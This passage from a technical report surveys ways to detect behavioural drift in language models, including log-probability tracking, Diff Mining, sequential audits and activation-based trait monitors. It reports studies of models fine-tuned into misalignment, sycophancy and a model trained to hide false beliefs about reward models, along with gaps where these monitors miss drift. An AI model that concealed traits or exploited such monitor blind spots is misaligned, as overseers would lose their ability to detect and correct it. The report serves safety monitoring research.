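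Both accounts concern rewards used in reinforcement learning. Neither reports implicit reward margins or the log-probabilities of fixed answers, so they provide no evidence on whether a margin would have moved before users noticed the change in behaviour. The cause of the goblin habit was discovered about four months after the first goblin count, when the next model had already started training on data that contained the habit.

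## Log-probability changes in models already in use

OpenAI could have scored a fixed set of answers under every version of ChatGPT, including versions it had already withdrawn. Users could not have done this, because calculating a margin requires the probability of every token in two given answers, and commercial services rarely provide those probabilities. Anyone can score answers under an open-weight model, although the copy that a host serves may differ from the released one.

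### What an outsider can see

Some APIs return log-probabilities with the text they generate, for the chosen token and a few of the most likely alternatives. In 2025, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues checked how common this was on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025). Of the 710 endpoints that answered a test request, 164 (23%) returned log-probabilities, for 5 to 20 tokens at each position. The 164 included xAI's models and several from OpenAI. Providers can also restrict access without notice. Within one hour on 24 September 2025, OpenAI began rejecting requests to its GPT-4.1 models through OpenRouter that asked for fewer than 16 tokens of output.

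These lists only cover text the model generates, so they don't directly give the probabilities of the prewritten answers in a test pair. If an API lets customers supply the beginning of an answer, they could score a test answer one token at a time. A 200-token answer would take 200 requests, and its total log-probability would be incomplete if any token fell outside the top 20.

Single-token answers are much easier to compare. If a multiple-choice question offers options A and B, both letters will usually be among the top 20 tokens, so the customer can compute the log-probability margin between them. Comparing two versions of the model requires only their margins, because the reference model cancels. But the customer must have recorded the old margin before the provider changed the model.

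### A test that needs one token

Chauvin and colleagues propose log-probability tracking, which tests whether an endpoint still gives the same probabilities as before but does not measure any behaviour. The customer sends the single letter "x" as a prompt, requests one token of output and records the returned log-probabilities.

Those numbers fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because a provider processes requests in batches and spreads them over different machines. The customer therefore collects several samples at two different times and averages each token's log-probability within each period. The test statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

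$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

where n is the number of different tokens in the samples, and the two terms are the averages for token i in the first and second period. If a token is missing from a sample, the method gives it the lowest log-probability in that sample.

A permutation test then checks whether S is larger than chance would produce. It repeatedly shuffles all the samples into two new groups and recalculates S. If very few shuffles give a value at least as large as the real one, the endpoint has probably changed.

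To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of small alterations to five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. They made 58 variants of each model by fine-tuning it on 1 to 512 ordinary chat examples, deleting some of its weights (pruning) or adding random noise to them. They compared their method with Model Equality Testing, which analyses longer samples of text, and with a test that tracks accuracy on 100 multiple-choice algebra questions.

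| Method | Detection score (0.5 is chance) | Smallest share of deleted weights it detects reliably | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 1/2 | $146 |

The detection score is the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a higher test statistic than comparing the original with itself. Each method therefore has to respond to changes and also pass a null test, in which the model is unchanged.

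Chauvin and colleagues tentatively conclude from the pruning results that their method is roughly 100 to 1,000 times more sensitive than Model Equality Testing, and 10 to 100 times more sensitive than the algebra test. The overall scores are much closer, and the confidence intervals for their method and the algebra test overlap. The evidence for the price difference is stronger, and the lower price makes hourly monitoring affordable.

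All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices to add a correction to them. In one model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to the limited form a LoRA correction can take. But they used the same very low learning rate for both kinds of training, so the benchmark may understate how detectable a typical LoRA update is.

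### What it found on live services

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They used a strict threshold, flagging a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or about 0.86 per endpoint per year. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable. None of the changes were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints.

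Nobody outside the providers knows how many of these alarms were correct, or what the changes did. Chauvin and colleagues contacted four providers. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of those said it makes changes regularly. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of their tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the tokenizer.

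That case shows why detecting any change is different from detecting drift. Like other endpoint checks, the method reacts to changes that don't matter, even a single training step on one ordinary conversation. The size of S does little to distinguish such changes from drift, because it measures how far the probabilities after "x" have moved, and no behaviour of interest depends on those probabilities.

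It can also miss a change that users would notice. For example, a provider could shorten its model's answers by making the end-of-answer token more likely, without changing the first token. Chauvin and colleagues consider such cases rare, and recommend using their cheap test first and investigating more fully when it detects a change.

### Changes that leave the weights alone

An alarm can go off even if nobody has trained the model further. In *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, Wu and Xu (2026) study what happens when different programs run the same weights. They work with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities, and split the change in logits into four parts:

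$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_{\text{operator}} + \varepsilon_{\text{format}} + \varepsilon_{\text{routing}} + \varepsilon_{\text{scheduling}}$$

The operator term comes from replacing one piece of code with another that is mathematically equivalent but rounds at different points. The format term comes from storing numbers with more or fewer bits. Routing sends the request to a different inference engine (the software that runs the model), and scheduling determines which other requests share its batch. The split isn't unique, because the size of each term depends on the order in which the changes are made.

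Wu and Xu measured these effects on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with 500 short questions. For each question they recorded the logits of all 152,064 possible first tokens and noted the largest change.

| Source | What they changed | Largest logit change, averaged over questions | Questions with a new likeliest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Attention code, 32-bit numbers | 0.00006 | 0% |
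| Operator | Attention code, 16-bit numbers (BF16) | 2.08 | 8.0% |
| Format | 32-bit to BF16 | 0.26 | 1.8% |
| Format | BF16 to simulated 8-bit weights | 0.99 | 3.6% |
| Routing | Hugging Face's engine to vLLM | 0.28 | 1.0% |
| Scheduling | Batch of 1 to batch of 50 | 0.28 | 1.0% |

In five of the seven alternative set-ups tested, the most likely token changed only among the 39 questions, out of 500, where the top two logits had been less than 0.25 apart. A new serving program might similarly switch some answers between refusal and compliance on borderline requests, where the two are almost equally likely. A test set of borderline requests would then show a change in refusals that training did not cause.

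This also affects developers who score the old version in one engine and the new version in another, because the difference between the margins then includes the difference between the engines. Every set-up that Wu and Xu tested reproduced its own logits exactly when they repeated 25 of the questions, so keeping the engine, number format and batch fixed should remove most of this problem. Developers who can't do that can run a null test by scoring the same weights in both engines, which measures how much the change of engine alone shifts the margin.

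### What an upper bound can rule out

A change in logits also limits how much a model's expected reward can change. Suppose a reward r gives every possible next token a score between −R and R. At sampling temperature T, which controls how random the model's choices are, Wu and Xu prove that

$$|\Delta r(x)| \;\le\; 2R\,\mathrm{TV}(x) \;\le\; \frac{R}{T}\,\max_v |\varepsilon_v(x)|$$

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities. It equals the total probability moved from some tokens to others. The average score changes most when all of this probability moves from tokens with a score of −R to tokens with a score of R, which changes the average by 2R per unit moved. This gives the first inequality. The second follows from a limit on how far a change in logits can move probabilities.

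The bound holds for any reward between −1 and 1, including one that measures a behaviour nobody has thought to test. For example, suppose a token scores 1 if it opens a refusal and −1 otherwise. Changing the batch size gave an average total variation distance of 0.011, so the average reward on those questions can't have changed by more than 0.022, and the share of answers that open with a refusal can't have changed by more than 1.1 percentage points. The bound doesn't depend on what caused the logits to change, so a developer could also use it to compare two sets of weights.

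A small bound can rule out a large shift, but only in the next token and on the prompts measured. Differences can add up over a longer answer. If every token had a total variation distance of 0.011, the bound for the whole answer would reach its maximum after about 90 tokens and could no longer rule out any shift. An average over ordinary questions can also miss a large change on a rare kind of prompt.

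A large bound, however, is not evidence of drift. When Wu and Xu switched the attention code in BF16, the largest change in any of a question's logits averaged 2.08. At T = 1, a change of that size would allow the reward to move across its entire range, yet the most likely token stayed the same on 92% of questions. The logit-based bound is especially loose because the largest change can be in the logit of a token the model would almost never write. Wu and Xu found that the actual total variation distance averaged about 7% of the limit implied by the logits, and they recommend setting limits on the probabilities directly.

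### Log-ratios weighted by probability

A developer can learn what has changed by looking at which tokens gained probability. The obvious measure is the log-ratio log(q/p), where p is a token's probability under the old version and q is its probability under the new one. Multiplying this by β gives the implicit reward of a one-token answer, with the old version as the reference model.

The trouble is that a vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens that make no sense as an answer. Their probabilities are so tiny that trivial changes produce enormous ratios. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, deal with this by weighting the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

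$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

They call it the mixture-weighted log-ratio. In an invented example, two versions of a model name the greatest thing in the world:

| Answer | Old probability | New probability | Log-ratio | Weighted log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stray piece of code | 0.000000000001 | 0.000000001 | 6.9 | 0.000000003 |
| "Goblins" | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 6.9 | 0.003 |
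| "Duty" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| "Love" | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.31 |

The plain log-ratio ranks the stray code level with "Goblins" and far above "Duty", although no user would ever see the code. The weighted version ranks "Duty" highest and "Love" lowest, and these are the words with the visible change.

To test the idea, Christian and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, to answer questions about the best or greatest thing with one of ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". They then ranked the whole vocabulary by each of eight candidate measures and counted how many of the ten words reached the top ten. When the test prompts had the same chat formatting as the training prompts, four measures placed all ten words in the top ten. These included the weighted log-ratio and a simpler version weighted by q alone, but not the plain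 log-ratio.

In the main text, Christian and colleagues describe the weighted log-ratio as the most sensitive measure they tested, but in the appendix they report that it tied with the simpler version when the formatting didn't match. They preferred the mixture weighting because swapping the two models then simply reverses the ranking.

Reading a few answers would have revealed this change, because the altered model answered every held-out test question with one of the ten words. The training used LoRA at 200 times the learning rate in TinyChange, so LoRA updates are not always hard to detect. The experiment shows that the measure can identify what changed when the change is large, but it doesn't test whether the measure can detect a subtle change.

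The weighting may even make drift harder to detect early, because it gives little weight to improbable tokens and therefore to behaviours that are still rare. In the table, "Goblins" has become a thousand times more likely, which might be the beginning of a habit, but its weighted score is about a hundredth of the score for "Duty".

Formatting tokens can also take up places in the ranking. When Christian and colleagues compared a Gemma model with a Llama model, the token that most distinguished Llama was "Freedom". For Gemma, it was the pair of asterisks that marks bold text, followed by "Love".

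### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, also compare two models token by token, but they keep the improbable tokens and rely on repetition to separate signal from noise. They run a base model and its fine-tuned version over about 1,000 passages of ordinary web text. At each of the first 30 positions, they list the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then report the tokens that appear on the most lists. A small increase that recurs across many passages therefore stands out more than a large one that occurs once.

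One test used a small Qwen model that had been fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. On unrelated web text, the fine-tuned model gave "cake" a higher logit than the base model did at 29,862 of 30,000 positions. "Cake" would still be a very unlikely next word at most of those positions, so sampling text from the model on the same passages would probably not have revealed the change.

Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data makes such traces fainter. With up to twice as much ordinary text as cake text, Diff Mining still found a higher share of relevant tokens than a competing method that uses internal activations. An AI agent asked to guess the subject of the training also scored higher with Diff Mining's list than with the other method's.

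Diff Mining can detect a trait that the training data never mentions, because it examines the models themselves. Kocher and colleagues applied it to a model that had learned to prefer cats from sequences of numbers written by another model, and the token "cats" came first on the list. OLMo 3's sycophancy was a similar case.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had been further trained to hide its 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. One pass over web text produced tokens related to at least a third of these beliefs. For instance, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one belief was that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate.

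That is impressive for a search with no prior hints, but most of the beliefs may have gone unnoticed. The success rate is also generous, because Kocher and colleagues had the list of beliefs when they matched tokens to them. They count "math" as a hit for the belief that reward models give higher scores to answers that reassure users about the difficulty of maths. An auditor who saw only "math" would have had little chance of guessing that belief. The top 52 tokens also included digits and common words such as "for" and "with".

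The choice of text also affects the results. When Kocher and colleagues switched to multilingual text, colour words appeared, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish. With a set of maths problems, the word "odds" appeared, which matched a belief about how to write probabilities. A developer who used only English web text would have missed both.

Some tokens that become more likely have no obvious connection to the purpose of the training. For example, adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data often raised the probability of pornographic words. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the added text may contain such language, or that the extra training may undo earlier suppression of it. Undoing that suppression would be genuine drift, but the list of tokens can't show which explanation is right.

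They also tried a version that sorts the tokens into topics. For a model trained on both baking and computer code, it produced one topic for each subject, but the other three topics contained words in capitals, word endings and miscellaneous capitalised words. Averaging the logit changes over all positions worked worse, giving noisy results or none.

Diff Mining would work better on a habit with its own vocabulary, such as the goblins, than on sycophancy, which can take almost any wording. It needs two models with the same tokenizer and access to their full lists of logits. Kocher and colleagues suggest that it could work with the short lists some APIs return, by filling in missing values and sampling repeatedly. But a word like "chocolate" will rarely be among the 20 most likely continuations of an unrelated passage, so an outsider would probably miss most of what the method finds.

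A developer has the full lists of tokens and can use them to decide which test pairs to write. If the log-probability of "chocolate" rises, scoring two versions of the same recipe, one with chocolate and one without, would show whether the model now favours the ingredient or is only more likely to mention it. Before running a behavioural audit, the developer can also score that pair under every earlier version of the model to find out when the preference appeared.

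## Testing a proxy against measured behaviour

To test a proxy, a developer needs some updates that change the behaviour, some that don't, and a measurement of the behaviour good enough to tell them apart. Errors in that measurement can make a correct proxy look wrong.

### A test that stops once the evidence is strong

*An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He et al., 2025) presents a statistical test of whether a behaviour has changed between two versions of a model. The test needs only the models' answers, so an outsider can run it through an API. Both versions answer the same stream of prompts, and a scoring function rates each answer between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity.

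The test treats each prompt as a bet that the behaviour has changed. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1, and each prompt multiplies that wealth by a factor:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \varphi(b_t) - \varphi(b'_t)}{e^{\varepsilon}}$$

Here b and b′ are the scores of the old and new versions' answers, and ε is a tolerance, set to zero if any change matters. The function φ is a small neural network trained on the earlier prompts to give higher values to scores typical of the old version and lower values to scores typical of the new one. Its output stays between −½ and ½, so the wealth never becomes negative.

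If the behaviour hasn't changed, the old and new scores have the same distribution, so φ(b) − φ(b′) averages zero however good the network is, and the gambler can't expect to gain. By Ville's inequality, wealth that starts at 1 and doesn't grow on average has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. A developer who announces a change when the wealth reaches 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, even when checking after every prompt. An ordinary significance test no longer guarantees its false-alarm rate when it is checked repeatedly. If a real change makes the wealth grow by 1% per prompt, the alarm comes after about 300 prompts.

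A positive ε lets small changes pass. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two versions as the largest average value of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any network of the chosen type can achieve. If the distance is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which never exceeds e^ε, so the wealth still doesn't grow on average. One of their tolerances for toxicity was 0.0038, the distance between Llama 3 8B and the same model under different sampling settings.

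To test the method, the researchers fine-tuned three small chat models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each. Within 2,000 samples, the test detected even the Llama versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time. When both sets of answers came from the same model, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% over 4,000 samples. In another experiment, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of tasks unrelated to toxicity, and the test could distinguish all five resulting models from the original. One of them was more toxic than a version of Llama deliberately trained to refuse less.

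The test detects whether a behaviour has changed, but not by how much or whether for the better. It also needs a scoring function for the behaviour, and it can miss a change that appears only under a rare trigger. The lack of an alarm is weak evidence of stability, since the wealth might have reached the alarm threshold of 20 with more prompts. Checking whether a proxy moves further for larger shifts requires a measure of their size.

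### An instrument with a stated precision

Kaplan measured behavioural drift by asking each model 30 questions about self-interest and 30 about accepting human oversight, each in six wordings, and by giving it 35 harmful requests. Another language model classified every reply as aligned or not. Drift is the difference between two versions of a model in the share of replies classified as aligned. Different wordings of a question tend to get similar replies, so Kaplan calculated the confidence intervals by counting each question, with all its wordings, as one unit of evidence.

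For the null test, each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two samples typically differed by about three percentage points, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, as expected by chance. Most of the noise came from randomness in the models' answers and only 2–16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier.

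The smallest shift the instrument can detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. Halving this shift takes four times as many questions. With 30 questions, the smallest detectable shift was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the aligned answer and between 6.5 and 11 points for less consistent models. For the harmful requests, it was 11 to 23 points. Many published misalignment rates are far smaller than these shifts. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model.

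To create drift of known strength, Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, on 6,000 answers to medical questions. Kaplan raised the share of harmful answers while keeping the questions and the number of examples the same. The reference was a version trained only on correct answers, which separates the effect of the harmful content from that of fine-tuning itself.

| Harmful share of training answers | Change in aligned rate, reasoning on | Change in aligned rate, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading (share of full shift) |
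|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 100% |

With reasoning on, the 75% model was within about three points of the reference, and a developer might well have taken that as proof that its behaviour was stable. The developer would then have concluded that a proxy that rose steadily with the dose gave false alarms at 25%, 50% and 75%, although those alarms were correct with reasoning off.

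In a separate run, just 256 tokens of reasoning masked most of the change, reducing the drift at the 75% dose from 21 points to 5. Replacing the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots also seemed to reduce the drift, but the effect was smaller and less certain. Kaplan found little sign that the model reasoned its way to a misaligned position and then gave an acceptable answer. Reasoning may reduce the drift because the training examples contained none, so they mainly changed how the model answers directly. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning would test this.

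A margin on fixed pairs is usually computed by scoring each answer straight after the prompt, which resembles running the model with reasoning off. The margin should therefore be compared with behaviour measured both with reasoning on and with it off. If it agreed with behaviour only when reasoning was off, it would measure what the weights have learned but would poorly predict what users see with reasoning on.

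### Choosing the right behaviour to measure

A measure can also fail because it averages over the wrong things. Studies of emergent misalignment often report one rate, based on eight open-ended questions. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared that rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and tested the resulting models on 3,202 items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data.

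The single rate tracked the average size of the shift well, but it was a poor guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Models trained on insecure code averaged 0.00 on the eight questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. A proxy for discrimination that moved in those models would have correctly detected this change, but a developer relying on the single rate would have counted it as a false alarm.

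Domingues and colleagues also checked whether the models had become less capable. Ministral-3-14B, the model whose behaviour shifted most, lost 6.7 points on tests of knowledge, maths and instruction following, so part of its apparent misalignment may reflect lost ability. A validation study needs the same check, because a proxy that tracks lost ability could be mistaken for a good detector of drift.

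When a proxy moves but none of the listed behaviours has changed, a developer can search for unlisted changes before calling it a false alarm. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this with language models in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. The two versions of the model being compared answer the same prompts, grouped by topic. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers per topic and proposes a difference. Another then scores new answers by how well they fit that description, without being told which version wrote them. A correction for multiple testing limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

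In tests on a model with a hidden instruction to adopt one of 36 personas, the method recovered the persona in every run, although on average only 65% of the unrelated topics produced a matching description. An instructed persona is a strong change, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the method can detect subtle drift. Still, the method can show that an apparent false alarm was a real shift in something unexpected.

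### The monitor to beat

The strongest rival to a training-signal proxy reads activations. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, track seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (acceptance of correction), sycophancy and confidence. To find the direction for a trait, they give the original model system prompts that encourage it and others that discourage it, each with the same 30 questions. The direction is the difference between the average activations in the two conditions, scaled to length one:

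$$d = \frac{\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}}{\|\bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}\|}$$

Every ten training steps, the monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through the model, averages the activations at the end of the prompts, and measures how far the average has moved along each of seven directions. A random forest, a standard machine-learning method, converts the seven measurements for each checkpoint (a saved version of the model) into a predicted misalignment rate. The monitor flags a checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

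Nghiem and colleagues calibrated the monitor on four datasets and tested it on three others. Four models, three datasets and three random seeds gave 36 runs with 13 checkpoints each, or 468 in total, of which 217 were truly above the threshold. The monitor missed four of the 217 and flagged five of the 251 safe ones. Other signals did worse:

| Signal | Misaligned checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
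|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Overall size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |

Seven random directions missed 43.9%, so the choice of traits matters. The training loss comes from supervised fine-tuning, and Nghiem and colleagues didn't test a preference margin, so we don't know where one would rank. An advantage of a margin is that it needs only token probabilities, whereas the monitor needs activations and a set of earlier runs with measured misalignment.

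The monitor's accuracy depends heavily on how closely a new run resembles the calibration runs. When Nghiem and colleagues switched from LoRA to full fine-tuning without adjusting the threshold, the monitor missed about 22% of misaligned checkpoints. The random forest missed all misaligned checkpoints when applied without recalibration to a larger, 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Refitting it on runs of that model reduced the share missed to 16.4%. Recalibration didn't restore reliable detection for models that were already misaligned when training began.

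### Harmless updates that move the reading

Any fine-tuning changes a model's internal state, so a monitor could score well just by detecting a lot of training. To rule this out, Nghiem and colleagues took a dataset of dangerous advice on extreme sports and had GPT-4o write a safe answer to each question. They then fine-tuned four models on each version with identical settings.

Training on the dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4–26.4%, and training on the safe ones produced at most 0.46%. In Llama, however, the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, so a monitor that used only the size of the movement would have had trouble separating them. A monitor that used all seven directions could also use the pattern of movement, which differed between safe and dangerous training. It missed 6.2% of misaligned checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

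Kaplan's readings show the same problem for a single trait. Training Qwen on correct medical advice shifted its power-seeking reading without making its behaviour more self-interested. Harmful answers shifted the reading further, by about half as much. A developer who compared the fine-tuned model only with the original would have seen a large rise in the power-seeking reading after harmless training.

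Harmless data can also cause real drift. After training on correct medical advice, Llama's refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 points, and Qwen's fell by 31 points with reasoning off. If a refusal margin moves during such an update, the alarm may well be correct. The developer has to measure the behaviour in the benign run too, instead of assuming that harmless data left it unchanged.

### A validation protocol

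These experiments suggest six tests for a proxy. No published study has put an implicit reward margin through all of them.

| Test | What to compare | What a working proxy does |
|---|---|---|
| Null test | Two training runs on the same data with different random seeds | Differs by an amount small enough to set a useful alarm threshold |
| Benign update of equal size | Harmful and harmless answers to the same prompts, with the same settings | Moves clearly further when the behaviour changes |
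| Graded doses | Several runs with a rising share of harmful answers | Moves further as the measured behaviour shifts further |
| Length-matched and reworded pairs | The same behaviour tested with different texts | Moves in the same direction by a similar amount |
| Pairs on an unrelated behaviour | For example, refusal pairs in a run that changes only sycophancy | Stays within the range of the null test |
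| Held-out type of drift | A source of drift that played no part in choosing the threshold | Still raises the alarm |

The null test has to compare separate training runs, because scoring the same weights twice does not measure ordinary variation in training. In Kaplan's study, internal readings from two runs with different seeds differed by up to about 20% of the full shift. Resampling the test prompts changed the readings by only 1–3%, so error bars based on the prompts alone would have been far too narrow.

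Suppose the margin on a set of sycophancy pairs typically differs by 0.1 between two runs on the same data. A harmless update raises it by 0.30, and an update with 25% sycophantic answers raises it by 0.35. The sycophantic answers account for only 0.05 of that rise, which one pair of runs can't distinguish from chance, even though the full 0.35 is large compared with the noise. If an update with 75% sycophantic answers raised the margin by 0.90, the difference would be 0.60, which is much more convincing.

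The dose is only a means of producing drift, so the developer should plot the proxy against the measured behaviour rather than against the dose. In Llama, most of the shift in both had happened by a harmful share of 75%. If the proxy had kept rising in proportion to the dose, it would have been measuring the training data instead of the model's behaviour.

The length-matched and reworded pairs address the unrelated causes in the earlier table. Pairs on an unrelated behaviour test whether the proxy is specific to the target behaviour. Bhandari and colleagues' honesty margin would probably have failed this test, because training on instruction following raised it more than training on honesty did. Log-probability tracking would fail the benign test, because it is designed to react to any change.

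The hardest test of a monitor uses a type of drift withheld from calibration. It is also the test most like real use, where the next problem may have a new cause. When Nghiem and colleagues withheld all their harmful-advice datasets, the monitor still missed only 7.6% of misaligned checkpoints. When they also withheld the extreme-sports data, the only remaining dataset that had made all four models clearly misaligned, it missed 68.0%. The monitor was unreliable when calibrated on few examples of misalignment.

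Developers should fix the threshold before these tests begin. The number of separate training runs matters more than the number of checkpoints, because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. If a proxy gives no false alarms in 20 independent benign updates, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 2% takes about 150 benign updates without a false alarm. Few developers will run that many just to test a proxy, but they can save the proxy's readings from routine updates whose behaviour they measured anyway.

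The proxy also has to be tested on the model it will monitor. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that insecure code caused consistent misalignment only in their largest open models, above 200 billion parameters. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between misalignment and size in their eight models. Until researchers understand why these findings differ, results from a small model are weak evidence about a large one.

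### Lead time

A proxy's lead time is the number of training steps between its alarm and the point at which the behaviour crosses a threshold. The measured lead time depends on how small a shift the behavioural test can detect. Suppose a behaviour worsens by one percentage point every ten steps and the proxy raises an alarm at step 60. A test that can detect a 3-point shift finds the drift at about step 30, so the proxy is 30 steps late. A test that can detect only shifts of 11 points or more finds it at about step 110, so the same proxy appears 50 steps early.

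Nghiem and colleagues compared their monitor's alarms with measured behaviour in 24 runs that became misaligned. The monitor gave an alarm before the misalignment rate crossed 6% in four runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The average lead was 0.4 steps, so they recommend the monitor mainly for deciding which checkpoints to test.

More warning may be possible when the unwanted behaviour develops late. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared them, checkpoint by checkpoint, with copies trained on secure code. Seven combinations of model and random seed became significantly misaligned. At the last checkpoint before that happened, these runs had learned an average of 93% of the coding task (range 75% to 100%).

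That figure refers to progress on the task, not time. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40, and the last safe checkpoint came at about step 21 on average across all seven cases. A developer could therefore have avoided most of the misalignment without a drift detector by stopping training when the task score levelled off. The same pattern helps explain why training loss is such a poor warning of misalignment, because most of the drop in loss can happen before the misalignment starts.

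The window may be narrower than measured. A checkpoint counted as safe if three answers to each of 240 prompts showed no significant difference from the secure-code model's, so a small shift could have been missed. The window also depends on the task. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained models on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after only 38.6% of task progress, and stopping early never both avoided misalignment and kept 90% of the task performance. In two of the insecure-code runs, answers to factual questions became less truthful when the model had learned 5.9% of the task in one and 0.0% in the other, so a proxy that gives a signal only after the task is learned could not have given a warning in those runs.

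A training signal can also change after the behaviour does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, describes runs in which an agent's strategy broke down about 15 steps before its reward collapsed. The number of turns per episode revealed the problem earlier than the reward did. Counting turns takes about as little effort as reading the reward, so any comparison of lead times should include a simple behavioural count.

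### What false alarms cost

Even an accurate proxy gives many false alarms when drift is rare. Suppose a developer makes 200 updates, of which 10 cause drift, and the proxy detects 90% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It catches 9 of the 10 and raises 19 false alarms, so only about a third of its 28 alarms are correct. Lowering the false alarm rate to 2% leaves about 4 false alarms and makes roughly 70% of the alarms correct.

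The last two rows below apply the error rates from Nghiem and colleagues' test to the same 200 updates. The comparison is only illustrative because those rates are for checkpoints, not whole updates.

| Proxy | Drifting updates caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 190 | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 10% false alarms | 9 | 19 | 32% |
| 90% detection, 2% false alarms | 9 | 4 | 70% |
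| Training loss | 5 | 30 | 15% |
| Seven trait directions | 10 | 4 | 72% |

In the original test, 213 of the trait monitor's 218 alarms (98%) were correct. The error rates are the same in both calculations, but 46% of the test checkpoints were misaligned, compared with 5% of these invented updates. A developer should therefore ask for the two error rates and use them, with the expected frequency of drift, to calculate the share of alarms that would be correct.

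Whether 19 false alarms are too many depends on what happens after an alarm. If each alarm triggers a behavioural test, the developer runs 28 tests instead of 200 and misses one drifting update. If each alarm blocks a launch, the developer delays 19 harmless updates. Following each alarm with a test like that of Richter and colleagues, at a 5% false alarm rate, would wrongly confirm only about one of the 19 false alarms. If the test detected 80% of real shifts, it would also confirm about 7 of the 9 correct alarms.

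More frequent checks produce more false alarms. With a 2% false alarm rate at each of 20 checkpoints, a harmless run has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. The true figure is usually lower because neighbouring checkpoints are similar, so their errors are related. Monitoring ten behaviours at once also raises the chance of a false alarm. The safest course is to measure the false alarm rate for a whole run, using every checkpoint and every set of pairs that the developer plans to use.

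### When training optimises the proxy

A proxy that passes all these tests can still stop working if developers start to optimise it. The tests show that the proxy and the behaviour change together under ordinary updates. Optimising the proxy produces a different kind of update, which favours any change that improves the proxy's value, including changes that don't affect the behaviour.

Choosing between checkpoints by their proxy scores is a mild form of optimising against the proxy. Suppose the proxy equals the true quality of the behaviour plus an independent random error with the same standard deviation. If a developer saves 20 versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will on average be about 2.6 of these standard deviations above the mean. Only half of that difference, about 1.3, reflects better behaviour, and the rest is random error. The selection still improves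 the behaviour on average, but the selected model's score overestimates how well it behaves.

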